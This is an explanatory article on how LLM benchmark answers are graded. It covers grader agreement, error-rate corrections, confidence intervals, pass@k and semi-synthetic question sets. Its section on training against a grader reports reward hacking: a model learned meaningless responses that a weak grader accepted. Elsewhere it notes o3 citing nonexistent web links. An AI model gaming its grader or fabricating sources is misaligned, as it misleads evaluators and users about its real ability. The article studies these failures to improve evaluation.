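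A high step score is decent evidence that a model made progress, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may have made little progress or may have used a different method from the reference solution.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Final-answer marking has the opposite weakness, because it gives full credit to a response whose reasoning is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the reasoning errors in their 24 flawed solutions, out of 154 with correct answers, by the role each error played:

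| Type of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned line of thought, or repaired before the end | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a number or some algebra, but too small to affect the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

Only the last two models were simply lucky. One question asked how a mute changes the sound of a violin, including whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that the frequency goes down because an amplitude does. It does go down, but because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many of a set of values in a theory with extra dimensions lie below 14. The model thought that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

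Both answers were easy to guess because one was either "up" or "down" and the other was a small whole number. Lucky guesses may be more common in benchmarks that keep multiple-choice and recall questions. The team also knew the reference answers when they settled the final labels, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports more serious flaws in competition mathematics, though its judges were language models. For one model, they found an average of 0.17 "fatal" defects per solution when the final answer was correct and 2.31 when it was wrong. This gap suggests that the final answer is, on average, a good guide to the reasoning. Some of the defects found in solutions with correct answers may be false alarms, so the 0.17 average isn't directly comparable with the two cases in 154.

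If these results are typical, a correct answer that is hard to guess usually comes with a sound argument, and a rubric that deducts points for every false statement would mostly penalize harmless slips. Deducting points only from the first error onward would be difficult, because annotators often disagree about where that error is. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error.

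## How reliable are human and model graders?

Researchers usually check a model grader by comparing its marks with those of human graders. This only works if the human marks are good, which depends on what the graders are asked to mark.

People agree well on short answers when they can see the reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,989 university- and competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A model answered each question, and two annotators decided whether its response matched the reference answer. Their agreement was between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. They discussed disputed cases and refined the rules as they went, for instance by accepting "NaCl" for "sodium chloride", and this process probably raised their agreement.

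Graders agree less when they have to decide whether the question itself is sound, as in Ansari and colleagues' physics audit. Long answers are also harder to grade, because graders must weigh several qualities against each other.

### When experts prefer different answers

In *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), specialists marked answers about climate change. The questions came from users of a climate chatbot, and the answers were about 500 words long, with references and sometimes images. The specialists saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. For most questions, their choices formed loops, in which they preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

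The team then compared three sets of graders. The "Experts" were mostly PhD students and postdocs. The "Scientists" were six senior academics from the team. The model grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rubric for each question. The scores below use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three comparisons in four. People produced the "Hybrid" answers with help from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

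| Source of the answer | Model grader | Experts | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Hybrid | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

The order within each column matters more than the values, because each set of graders judged a different set of comparisons. GPT-5 ranked first with the model grader and last with the Experts.

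Huebscher and colleagues suspect familiarity bias. The Experts had spent the earlier stages editing and comparing answers written with Gemini and may have become used to its style. GPT-5 is terser and uses more mathematical notation. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. GPT-5 also provided no images, an omission the Experts penalized, while the Scientists considered images secondary. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the comparison with experts who had never worked with Gemini.

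The Scientists mostly agreed with the model grader, which the team takes as support for it. But they judged only 72 comparisons, picked from cases where the Experts and the model grader had disagreed, and their scores are uncertain by more than 100 points either way. They had also edited the rubrics that the model grader used, which made some agreement likely. Models often give their own writing higher scores, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers below those of three competitors, which does count in the model grader's favor.

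Lack of time is part of the problem. The Experts' judgments were more decisive on images and references than on knowledge, and Huebscher and colleagues think checking every technical detail in an advanced answer takes too long. If they are right, expertise doesn't help much unless the expert has hours to spend on each answer.

### What a single agreement figure hides

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this share for chance in the same way as Scott's pi, the measure that Chandak and colleagues used. The only difference is that kappa works out the chance agreement from the two graders' separate acceptance rates, $p$ and $q$, instead of their average:

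$$P_e=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With this change, a grader that approves everything gets a kappa of exactly 0.

Kappa still doesn't show which way a grader errs. Suppose three graders each mark the same 100 answers, of which 50 are correct:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.8 | 40% |
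| Lenient | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.8 | 60% |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.8 | 50% |

The graders look equally good, but the strict one gives the model a score 20 points lower than the lenient one does. They differ in sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of correct answers that a grader accepts. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The strict grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%, while the lenient one has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%.

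Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when it marks a model that gets half its answers right, but only 0.59 when it marks one that gets nine in ten right.

A model grader's agreement with people also depends on which people supply the marks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Across four qualities, such as coherence and relevance, one model grader's marks correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A correlation of 1 means two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

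The crowdworkers' marks were consistent with each other, which suggests they weren't careless. One crowdworker's marks had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' marks predicted the crowd's no better than the model grader's did, and making the model 64 times larger didn't improve its predictions. The two panels seem to have been rating different things. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' marks, but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's marks depended more on which article was being summarized.

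Both panels marked consistently enough that test makers would often trust them, but consistent graders can still mark the wrong thing. The study also doesn't establish what caused the gap between the panels, because they worked under different conditions. The experts could see each other's first-round marks before their second round. The panels were marking news summaries, whose quality is more a matter of taste than that of a physics answer. A similar gap could still appear with a long scientific answer if one panel checks the reasoning and another rewards clear writing.

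Medicine has the largest collection of such comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the VerifyBench team) reviews 134 studies that used model graders. When researchers compared a grader with people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. The studies use kappa for categories, correlations for scores and win rates for pairs, so a 0.8 in one study may mean something quite different from a 0.8 in another.

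### Rule-based graders against model graders

The strict grader in the table above is rule-based. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based graders, mainly on mathematics. It checked their verdicts against GPT-4o's, which closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (kappa of 0.93).

When a rule-based grader accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the graders accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. On general science questions, one of the better graders accepted just 47% of correct answers. Rule-based graders have trouble using context to recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same length of time, or that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle.

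Sensitivity also fell as the models giving the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues think this is because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. If they are right, a rule-based grader understates progress more as models improve. That would fit the many grader errors that Ansari and colleagues found when they audited GPT-5.6 Sol.

Model graders often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. In VerifyBench, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 94% of the correct answers but got only 84% of all its decisions right, which implies that it accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained specifically for grading, accepted only 85% of the correct answers but well under a tenth of the wrong ones, and got 91% of its decisions right. General models aren't always so lenient, though. Qwen3-14B, which could reason before deciding,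 accepted 94% of the correct answers and also got 91% of its decisions right.

Rule-based and model graders can be combined, with the model checking only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised sensitivity by about three points in mathematics, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. It also saves money, because the model doesn't have to grade the answers that the rules accept.

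### Correct answers in unfamiliar forms

Models can be too strict as well. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, built a test of graders called SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 items in each of five areas, each with a question, a reference answer and a response to judge. In each area, 350 of the responses are actual model responses and 150 are rewritten versions of correct answers. For the falling stone, such a rewrite might be "the speed at which each kilogram has 196 joules of kinetic energy", which works out to 19.8 m/s.

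| Grader | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.6% | 62.4% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% |

On the rewritten answers alone, GPT-5's accuracy fell below 50% in mathematics and physics. Since the rewrites were meant to be equivalent to the reference answers, GPT-5 probably made most of these errors by rejecting correct answers. Rewrites in these subjects can involve factoring an expression or expanding it as a series, and a grader has to do some algebra to see that the two forms agree.

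Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose items on which five models had disagreed, and favored those where models disagreed with the human experts, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5 misgrades a quarter of all physics answers. On two other tests of graders, GPT-5 was right 90% to 92% of the time. The human experts' standard for equivalence is also debatable. They accepted two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other, but a teacher might reasonably reject the answer in joules because the question asked for the stone's speed.

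SCI-Verifier-8B, a small model the team trained for grading, did slightly better than GPT-5 overall, but its training data came from the same process as the test, which gives it an advantage. General models grade more accurately when they reason first. This result is more useful to other test makers because it only requires generating some extra text.

The wording of the grading instructions also matters. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their grading prompt with another team's, one Qwen3 model's accuracy on an existing test fell from 88.7% to 75.4%. A benchmark that names its grading model but doesn't publish the prompt therefore hasn't fully described its grader.

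### Marks on a scale

The graders discussed so far decide only whether an answer is right. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested graders that give marks on a scale. It compared five grading methods and five models on four sets of responses that experts had already marked. Two of the sets are scientific. BioTAQ has 48 long answers on specialized biology, each marked by three biologists with doctorates. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, each marked from 0 to 6 by one biologist.

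The measure is the *normalized mean absolute error*, which is the average distance between the grader's mark $g_i$ and the experts' mark $e_i$, as a share of the length $R$ of the scale:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|g_i-e_i|}{R}$$

A grader that is always one mark off on a scale from 0 to 6 has an error of 0.167. These are the errors of GPT-4.1 with different methods, and of a small group of non-experts:

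| Grader | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the experts' rubric in one prompt | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4.1 checking one rubric item at a time | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 with a rubric that a model had refined | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4.1 with an automatically tuned prompt | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Non-expert people | 0.187 | – |

The simplest method did best. Its error was about 9 percentage points lower than the baseline grader's on TwistDNA, and up to 25 points lower on a set of responses to harmful requests. However, the baseline graders were weak models, a very small version of GPT-4.1 and an older model built for grading.

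Checking a rubric's items in separate steps doesn't always make grading easier. It seemed to help the smaller models on BioTAQ. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, perhaps because it had been losing track of items in long lists. GPT-4.1 could handle the whole list at once. Current graders are stronger than any model in the study, so they probably need this help even less.

The non-experts were three research assistants who had taken introductory college biology at most. They needed about four hours to grade the 48 answers, and Dev and colleagues estimate that the model cost less than a thousandth as much. The model's lower error is encouraging, but the difference was not statistically significant after the team accounted for differences between individual graders. Matching a beginner also isn't a high standard for grading specialized biology. It would be more useful to compare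 the model's error with that of a single expert, measured against other experts.

The average error can also make a bad grader look good. With the automatically tuned prompt, four models all had an error of 0.188 on TwistDNA, and their differences from the baseline were identical to four decimal places. This suggests that they all gave the same marks, perhaps the same mark to every log. If so, a grader that ignores the logs is off by only about 19% of the scale on average, because most of the experts' marks must lie close together. An error of 0.12 is hard to interpret without knowing the error of such a grader on the same set.

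### Answers that shouldn't pass

A tendency to accept wrong answers is most worrying when the grader has nothing solid to compare them with. In *CLINB*, Huebscher and colleagues replaced their detailed grading instructions with a simple request to choose the better answer. o3's score rose from 1019 to 1504, far ahead of every other model, even though about a quarter of the web links in its references didn't exist. The score for the hybrid answers, which people had edited, fell from 945 to 567.

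The instruction that mattered most required the grader to consider whether each link cited as evidence led to a real page, which a program checked. Without this check, o3 again came first. But the program could confirm only that a page existed, and up to half of the sources were inaccessible, often because of paywalls. A model could cite a real article that doesn't support its claim, and the grader might be unable to tell.

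Rubrics don't make model graders fully reliable. Huebscher and colleagues noticed that the model grader often gave high marks to unsupported statements that matched the rubric. It was stricter about missing references when it had no rubric. It also gave GPT-5 a higher score for images than it gave o3, although GPT-5 had provided none, perhaps because the rest of GPT-5's answers were strong.

Model graders can overlook even basic mismatches. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a competition in which graders received a text, a question and an answer that was supposed to rely only on the text, and marked the answer from 0 to 100. Some tests used garbled pairs of questions and answers, or answers to a different question, and the model graders wrongly rated both as acceptable.

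In one case, the grader, Gemma 3 27B, scored answers to a question about making insulin with bacteria, but the text was about a Czech political party. It gave 100 to a response that correctly said the text didn't contain the answer. It gave 95 to another that explained how to make insulin, which was reasonable biology but broke the rule about relying on the text. The grader seems to have used its own knowledge instead of the text. In another case, the right answer was "TRUE, SECTION C", and the grader gave "FALSE, SECTION C" full marks.

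These graders had no reference answer, and only a few teams took part, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in a well-designed benchmark. But they show that a test maker should include some obviously wrong answers when checking a grader, because a sample of ordinary responses may not contain any.

Other known biases have partial remedies. The healthcare review lists preferences for the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models. Test makers can hide which model wrote an answer and show each pair in both orders, as Huebscher and colleagues did. They can also average several graders' scores, which reduces random error but not a bias that all the graders share.

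### Training a model against a grader

Developers also use graders to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, including wrong ones that the grader accepts by mistake. If a grader wrongly accepts one strange kind of answer, benchmark scores will hardly change as long as models almost never give such answers. But if a model happens to give one during training, it may soon give almost nothing else, because each one earns a high score.

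Huang and colleagues observed this when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics with different graders. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, using the best version from each training run:

| Grader used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules, then a small general model | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same small model after training as a grader | 55.6% |

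On a fixed set of answers, the trained grader accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49% before training, and its acceptances were more often right. But after about 450 rounds of training a model with this grader, the grader's scores rose sharply while GPT-4o, used as an independent check, found fewer correct answers. The model had learned to give meaningless responses that the grader accepted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This also happened in general science, so it isn't limited to mathematics.

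The team then gave a range of graders 13 kinds of worthless answers. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but size was not the only factor. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, accepted only 1.2% of the answers on average, while a version of the same size specialized for mathematics accepted 12.0%.

The most robust graders were the xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. When one of them served as the grader for training another model, its scores stayed very close to GPT-4o's throughout. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that reasoning makes graders more accurate. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a grader's written reasoning toward the wrong verdict. If they are right, the best grader for a benchmark may be a poor choice for training. But the xVerify models also differ from the others in how they were trained, so the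 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Rubrics can also serve as the reward in training, as in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. This allows training on questions whose answers are too long to match against a reference answer, but it gives the model more to exploit. If a grader credits unsupported statements that match the rubric, as the one in *CLINB* often did, training would probably teach a model to mention as many likely rubric items as possible, whether or not it can support them.

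Training can also affect benchmark scores. If a model was trained against the grader a benchmark uses, or a closely related one, it may have learned which answers that grader scores highly as well as how to answer the questions. Chandak and colleagues worried that models would learn to fool answer matching, and Huang and colleagues' experiments show how that could happen without anyone intending it. The method they used to detect this also works for benchmarks: a different grader, or a person, marks a sample of the same answers, and evaluators look for models whose scores drop.

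## How much can grading errors and small samples move a score?

A grader's sensitivity and specificity are enough to work out how far its mistakes shift a score. Suppose a share $t$ of a model's answers is truly correct. The grader accepts most of these, and also accepts the wrong answers that it fails to reject. The share it marks correct is therefore

$$p = t\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-t)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

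Solving for $t$ gives the true accuracy:

$$t=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Two made-up graders show how much it can matter:

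| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported score | Calculation | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 85% | 40% | 0.25 / 0.80 | 31% |
| Strict | 80% | 99% | 47% | 0.46 / 0.79 | 58% |

If two teams used these graders on two different models, their reported scores would differ by 7 points when the real gap is 27.

A lenient grader can lower scores as well as raise them. For example, a grader that marks 15% of wrong answers and 95% of right answers as correct overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. It also shrinks the gap between two models by a fifth, but keeps them in the right order as long as those two rates are the same for both models.

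### Estimating the two rates

Testers calculate the rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both the grader and people have marked. They treat the human marks as the truth, so the correction can't fix errors caused by a defective reference answer that the people also relied on.

Estimates from a small calibration set are uncertain, and this adds to the uncertainty of the corrected score. If $n$ is the number of test answers, and people marked $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong responses for calibration, the standard error of $t$ is roughly

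$$\frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-t)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+t^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}}{s+c-1}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A range of about two standard errors either way is a *95% confidence interval*, which means that the method behind it captures the true value about 95% of the time.

Suppose the lenient grader marks 500 answers, and its error rates come from a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong responses. The raw score is 40%, give or take 4.3 points. The corrected score is 31%, give or take 8.2 points. With unlimited test answers, the calibration set alone would still leave an uncertainty of 6.2 points.

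Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of correct and wrong calibration responses to suit the grader. Here their rule gives about 144 wrong responses and 56 correct ones, because most of the model's answers are wrong and the grader makes more mistakes on those. This mix lowers the uncertainty slightly, from 8.2 to 7.7 points, without adding calibration responses.

They also give an example in which about 200 calibration responses produce an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is favorable because the corrected accuracy is zero and they cut off the part of the interval below zero. The lenient grader would need over 300 calibration responses, even with unlimited test answers.

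Human marks alone can give a more precise score than a corrected grader. If people marked 200 of the model's test answers, the uncertainty would be about 6.4 points, compared with 8.2 points using the corrected grader. Lee and colleagues show that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected grader to beat human marks alone, even with unlimited test answers. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

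Testers can reuse a calibration set for the next model without paying for more human marks, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

### When the error rates differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when they don't. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large graded them. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with the rates measured on Qwen:

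| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

The raw scores already ranked the models in the wrong order, and the correction made the error much larger. When the same sensitivity and specificity apply to both models, the correction divides the gap between their scores by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here that divisor was about 0.38, so a false gap of 12.7 points grew to 33. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have taken Qwen's lead as firmly established. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave a false gap of 22 points.

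Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false lead, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Another method has people mark a sample of each model's answers, then adjusts the average human mark using the grader's marks on the rest. This put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5.

These graders were unusually poor. They never saw the reference answer and had to judge whether the model's reasoning, with the final letter removed, led to the right option. Graders that compare answers with a reference do much better, so they should distort scores less. But leaderboard gaps are often small too. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and a grader rejects 95% of each model's wrong answers but accepts 95% of the first model's correct answers and 90% of the second's. The first model would appear to lead by 3 points.

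A grader's errors can put one model at a disadvantage even when the grader doesn't know which model it is marking. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that models produce different kinds of responses, and that a grader may handle some kinds worse than others. They cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three graders accepted 84% to 88% of the successful attempts when the records were short, but only 18% to 48% when they were long. A model that works in many steps would therefore lose credit. Asking the grader several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help, because if the grader is usually wrong about some kind of response, the majority vote will be wrong even more often.

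Ameur and colleagues ran a partly simulated test with four agents. Correcting the scores with the same pair of grader error rates for every agent never ranked the agents correctly in 250 tries, and the corrected scores were off by up to 24.5 points. When people marked a random sample of the agents' attempts, the average error stayed below 0.3 points. Random selection makes the sample representative even if nobody knows which responses confuse the grader.

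### Assuming only limits on the error

Testers who can't measure a grader's rates precisely may still be confident that they aren't below certain values. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what follows from that alone. If the sensitivity is at least $a$ and the specificity at least $b$, then

$$\frac{p+b-1}{b}\;\le\; t\;\le\;\frac{p}{a}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. For a reported score of 40%, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%, the true accuracy is between 25% and 44%. At the lower end, the grader accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. At the upper end, it accepts no wrong answers and misses a tenth of the correct ones.

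Under the same limits, a model with a reported score of 47% has a true accuracy between 34% and 52%. The ranges overlap, so these limits aren't enough to tell which model is better. Without any limits, the true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many answers the grader marks.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits on the grader's error rates to get a single estimate of accuracy instead of a range. They take a small set of responses marked by people and a large set marked only by the grader, and search for the accuracy and error rates that make all these marks most probable. The search considers only error rates within intervals calculated from the human marks, which stops it from settling on implausible values when there are few human marks.

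Shen and colleagues' method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the grader's confidence. The method hardly helps if its limits are too loose, and if they exclude the true rates, it produces an error that more data won't remove. It was tested on toxic comments and unsafe responses, so its benefit for scientific answers is unknown. It also assumes that all the responses come from the same model, so each model still needs its own human marks.

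### Too few questions

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty about whether a different set of equally good questions would have given the same score. For a score $p$ on $N$ independent questions with one attempt each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

FrontierScience's research track has 60 published questions. A score of 25% on that many questions has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 36%.

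The usual "two standard errors either way" breaks down for small tests and extreme scores. GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval would get an interval from 94% to 102%, and a perfect 50 out of 50 would get no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the *Wilson interval*:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

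with $z=1.96$ for 95%. It includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. For 49 out of 50, it runs from about 89.5% to 99.6%, and for 50 out of 50 from 92.9% to 100%. The real uncertainty is slightly greater because some of the TheoPhysEval problems are linked.

Testers comparing two models on the same questions should look at the questions that only one model solved. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, and Astra failed one. The case for Astra would be clearest if Opus also failed that problem, leaving three that only Astra solved. But if the two models were equally good, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance, so the test can't establish which is better.

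According to ExecutiveGov, a guide from the US standards institute NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Sampling error from the choice of questions affects only the second, which is usually the one people care about because they want to use the model on questions outside the test.

### More attempts or more questions?

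Asking each question several times takes less work than writing new ones, but it reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a model's varying answers. Suppose a model scores 25% on 60 questions because it always solves 15 and never solves the other 45. Repeating the test a thousand times gives the same result, and the standard error is still 5.6 points. If the model instead has a 25% chance of solving each question, asking each one four times halves the standard error. Using four times as many questions halves it in both cases.

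Real models can be much closer to the first case. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. The models ran with settings that keep answers fairly consistent, so repetition may help more with other settings.

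Treating the 495 attempts as 495 separate questions made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With proper intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend making two or three attempts per problem, enough to measure how much a model's answers vary, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

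### How pass@k raises a figure

Testers who do make several attempts must choose how to combine them. Here are two made-up models, one with a 20% chance on every question and one that always solves 30% of the questions and never the rest:

| Score | Variable model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean@k | 20% | 30% |
| Pass@4 | 59% | 30% |
| Pass@16 | 97% | 30% |
| All four attempts correct | 0.2% | 30% |

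The variable model's 97% measures what it can produce in 16 attempts, so a reader who took it for ordinary accuracy would be badly misled. The last row is a stricter score that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also describes, and it suits users who need the same right answer every time.

Pass@k also magnifies a lenient grader's mistakes. If a model is always wrong and the grader independently accepts 15% of its wrong answers, its mean@4 is 15%, but its pass@4 is 48% and its pass@16 is 93%. The effect is smaller if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and the grader keeps rejecting it.

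Rankings by pass@k can also be less stable than rankings by average accuracy. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On one set, rankings by average accuracy settled after about 44 attempts per question, and rankings by pass@k after about 70. On two other sets, rankings by pass@k often hadn't settled after 80 attempts.

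### What a report should state

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, tells evaluators to use the same grader for every model and to check it against human judgments on a representative sample. Fiedler's checklist also asks for the grader's error rates on each model. Taken together with the calculations above, this means that a report should give:

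- the number of questions, the version of the benchmark, and any questions that are linked or that the testers dropped
- what counts as a success, including any pass mark or partial credit
- the number of attempts per question, and whether the score is mean@k or pass@k
- the grader's exact version and instructions, and whether it saw the reference answer
- its sensitivity and specificity on each model's answers, with the size of the calibration set and who marked it
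- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by what method
- a confidence interval and the sources of error it includes, with a separate interval for the difference between any two models that the report ranks

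## How do people and models produce questions together?

Writing more questions is the surest way to reduce the uncertainty in a score, but expert questions are slow and costly to produce. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), which introduces a nuclear science benchmark, describes machine-generated questions as cheap to expand but often lower in quality. Many test makers therefore divide the work between people and models.

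Making a question involves four jobs: having the idea, wording it, supplying the answer and checking the result. These are common ways to divide them:

| How the question is made | Idea | Wording | Answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes it | Expert | Expert | Expert | Other experts |
| A program changes the numbers in a fixed problem | Person | Person | Program | People check the original |
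| Models turn a person's question into a template | Person | Person and models | Program | People check templates and a sample |
| Models select existing questions | Original writers | Original writers | Original writers | Models vote on relevance |
| A model reads a scientific paper | The paper's authors and the model | Model | Model, from the paper | Models, and people for a small sample |
| A model starts from a topic | Model | Model | Model | Models |

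*ABench-Physics* (2025) uses the second method for 100 physics problems. The TheoPhysEval experts did something similar by hand when they altered their own solved calculations.

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes training data close to the bottom of the table. Models choose the topics and write the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 solves each question several times. If no answer is known, the most common one becomes the reference answer, so a mistake that DeepSeek-R1 repeats often enough can become the reference.

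### What counts as semi-synthetic?

Researchers have no standard terms for semi-synthetic questions, which models produce from human material and people check. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field still needs an agreed classification. Researchers also use similar labels for quite different things.

*NuclearQAv2* uses "hybrid" for benchmarks that combine expert knowledge with automatic generation, which is close to the meaning here. *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data* (2025) uses it for a dataset that combines the characteristics of imaginary people with statistical models of who receives a treatment and what happens to them, which is unrelated to writing questions. A question set can also be mixed even though each question comes from either a person or a model. In *RealMedQA* (2024), medical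 students wrote some of the clinical questions and a language model wrote others.

Leban and Saarinen (2026) copy the mix of components in *CausalDS* from real datasets, so their description of its generated data and stories as "completely synthetic" can be misleading.

Some researchers plant errors in real papers to test AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four planted errors each. Researchers know the reference answer because they planted the errors, though a change meant as an error may turn out not to be one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the researchers checked 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

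### Questions drawn from papers

The largest sets come from published papers, because a model can process thousands of them and write several questions about each. *SciQAG* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, based on 22,743 papers in the physical sciences. GPT-4 wrote ten questions with answers for each of 426 papers, and the team used these 4,260 examples to train a smaller, cheaper model. For each remaining paper, the smaller model listed 15 keywords and then wrote ten questions and answers based on them.

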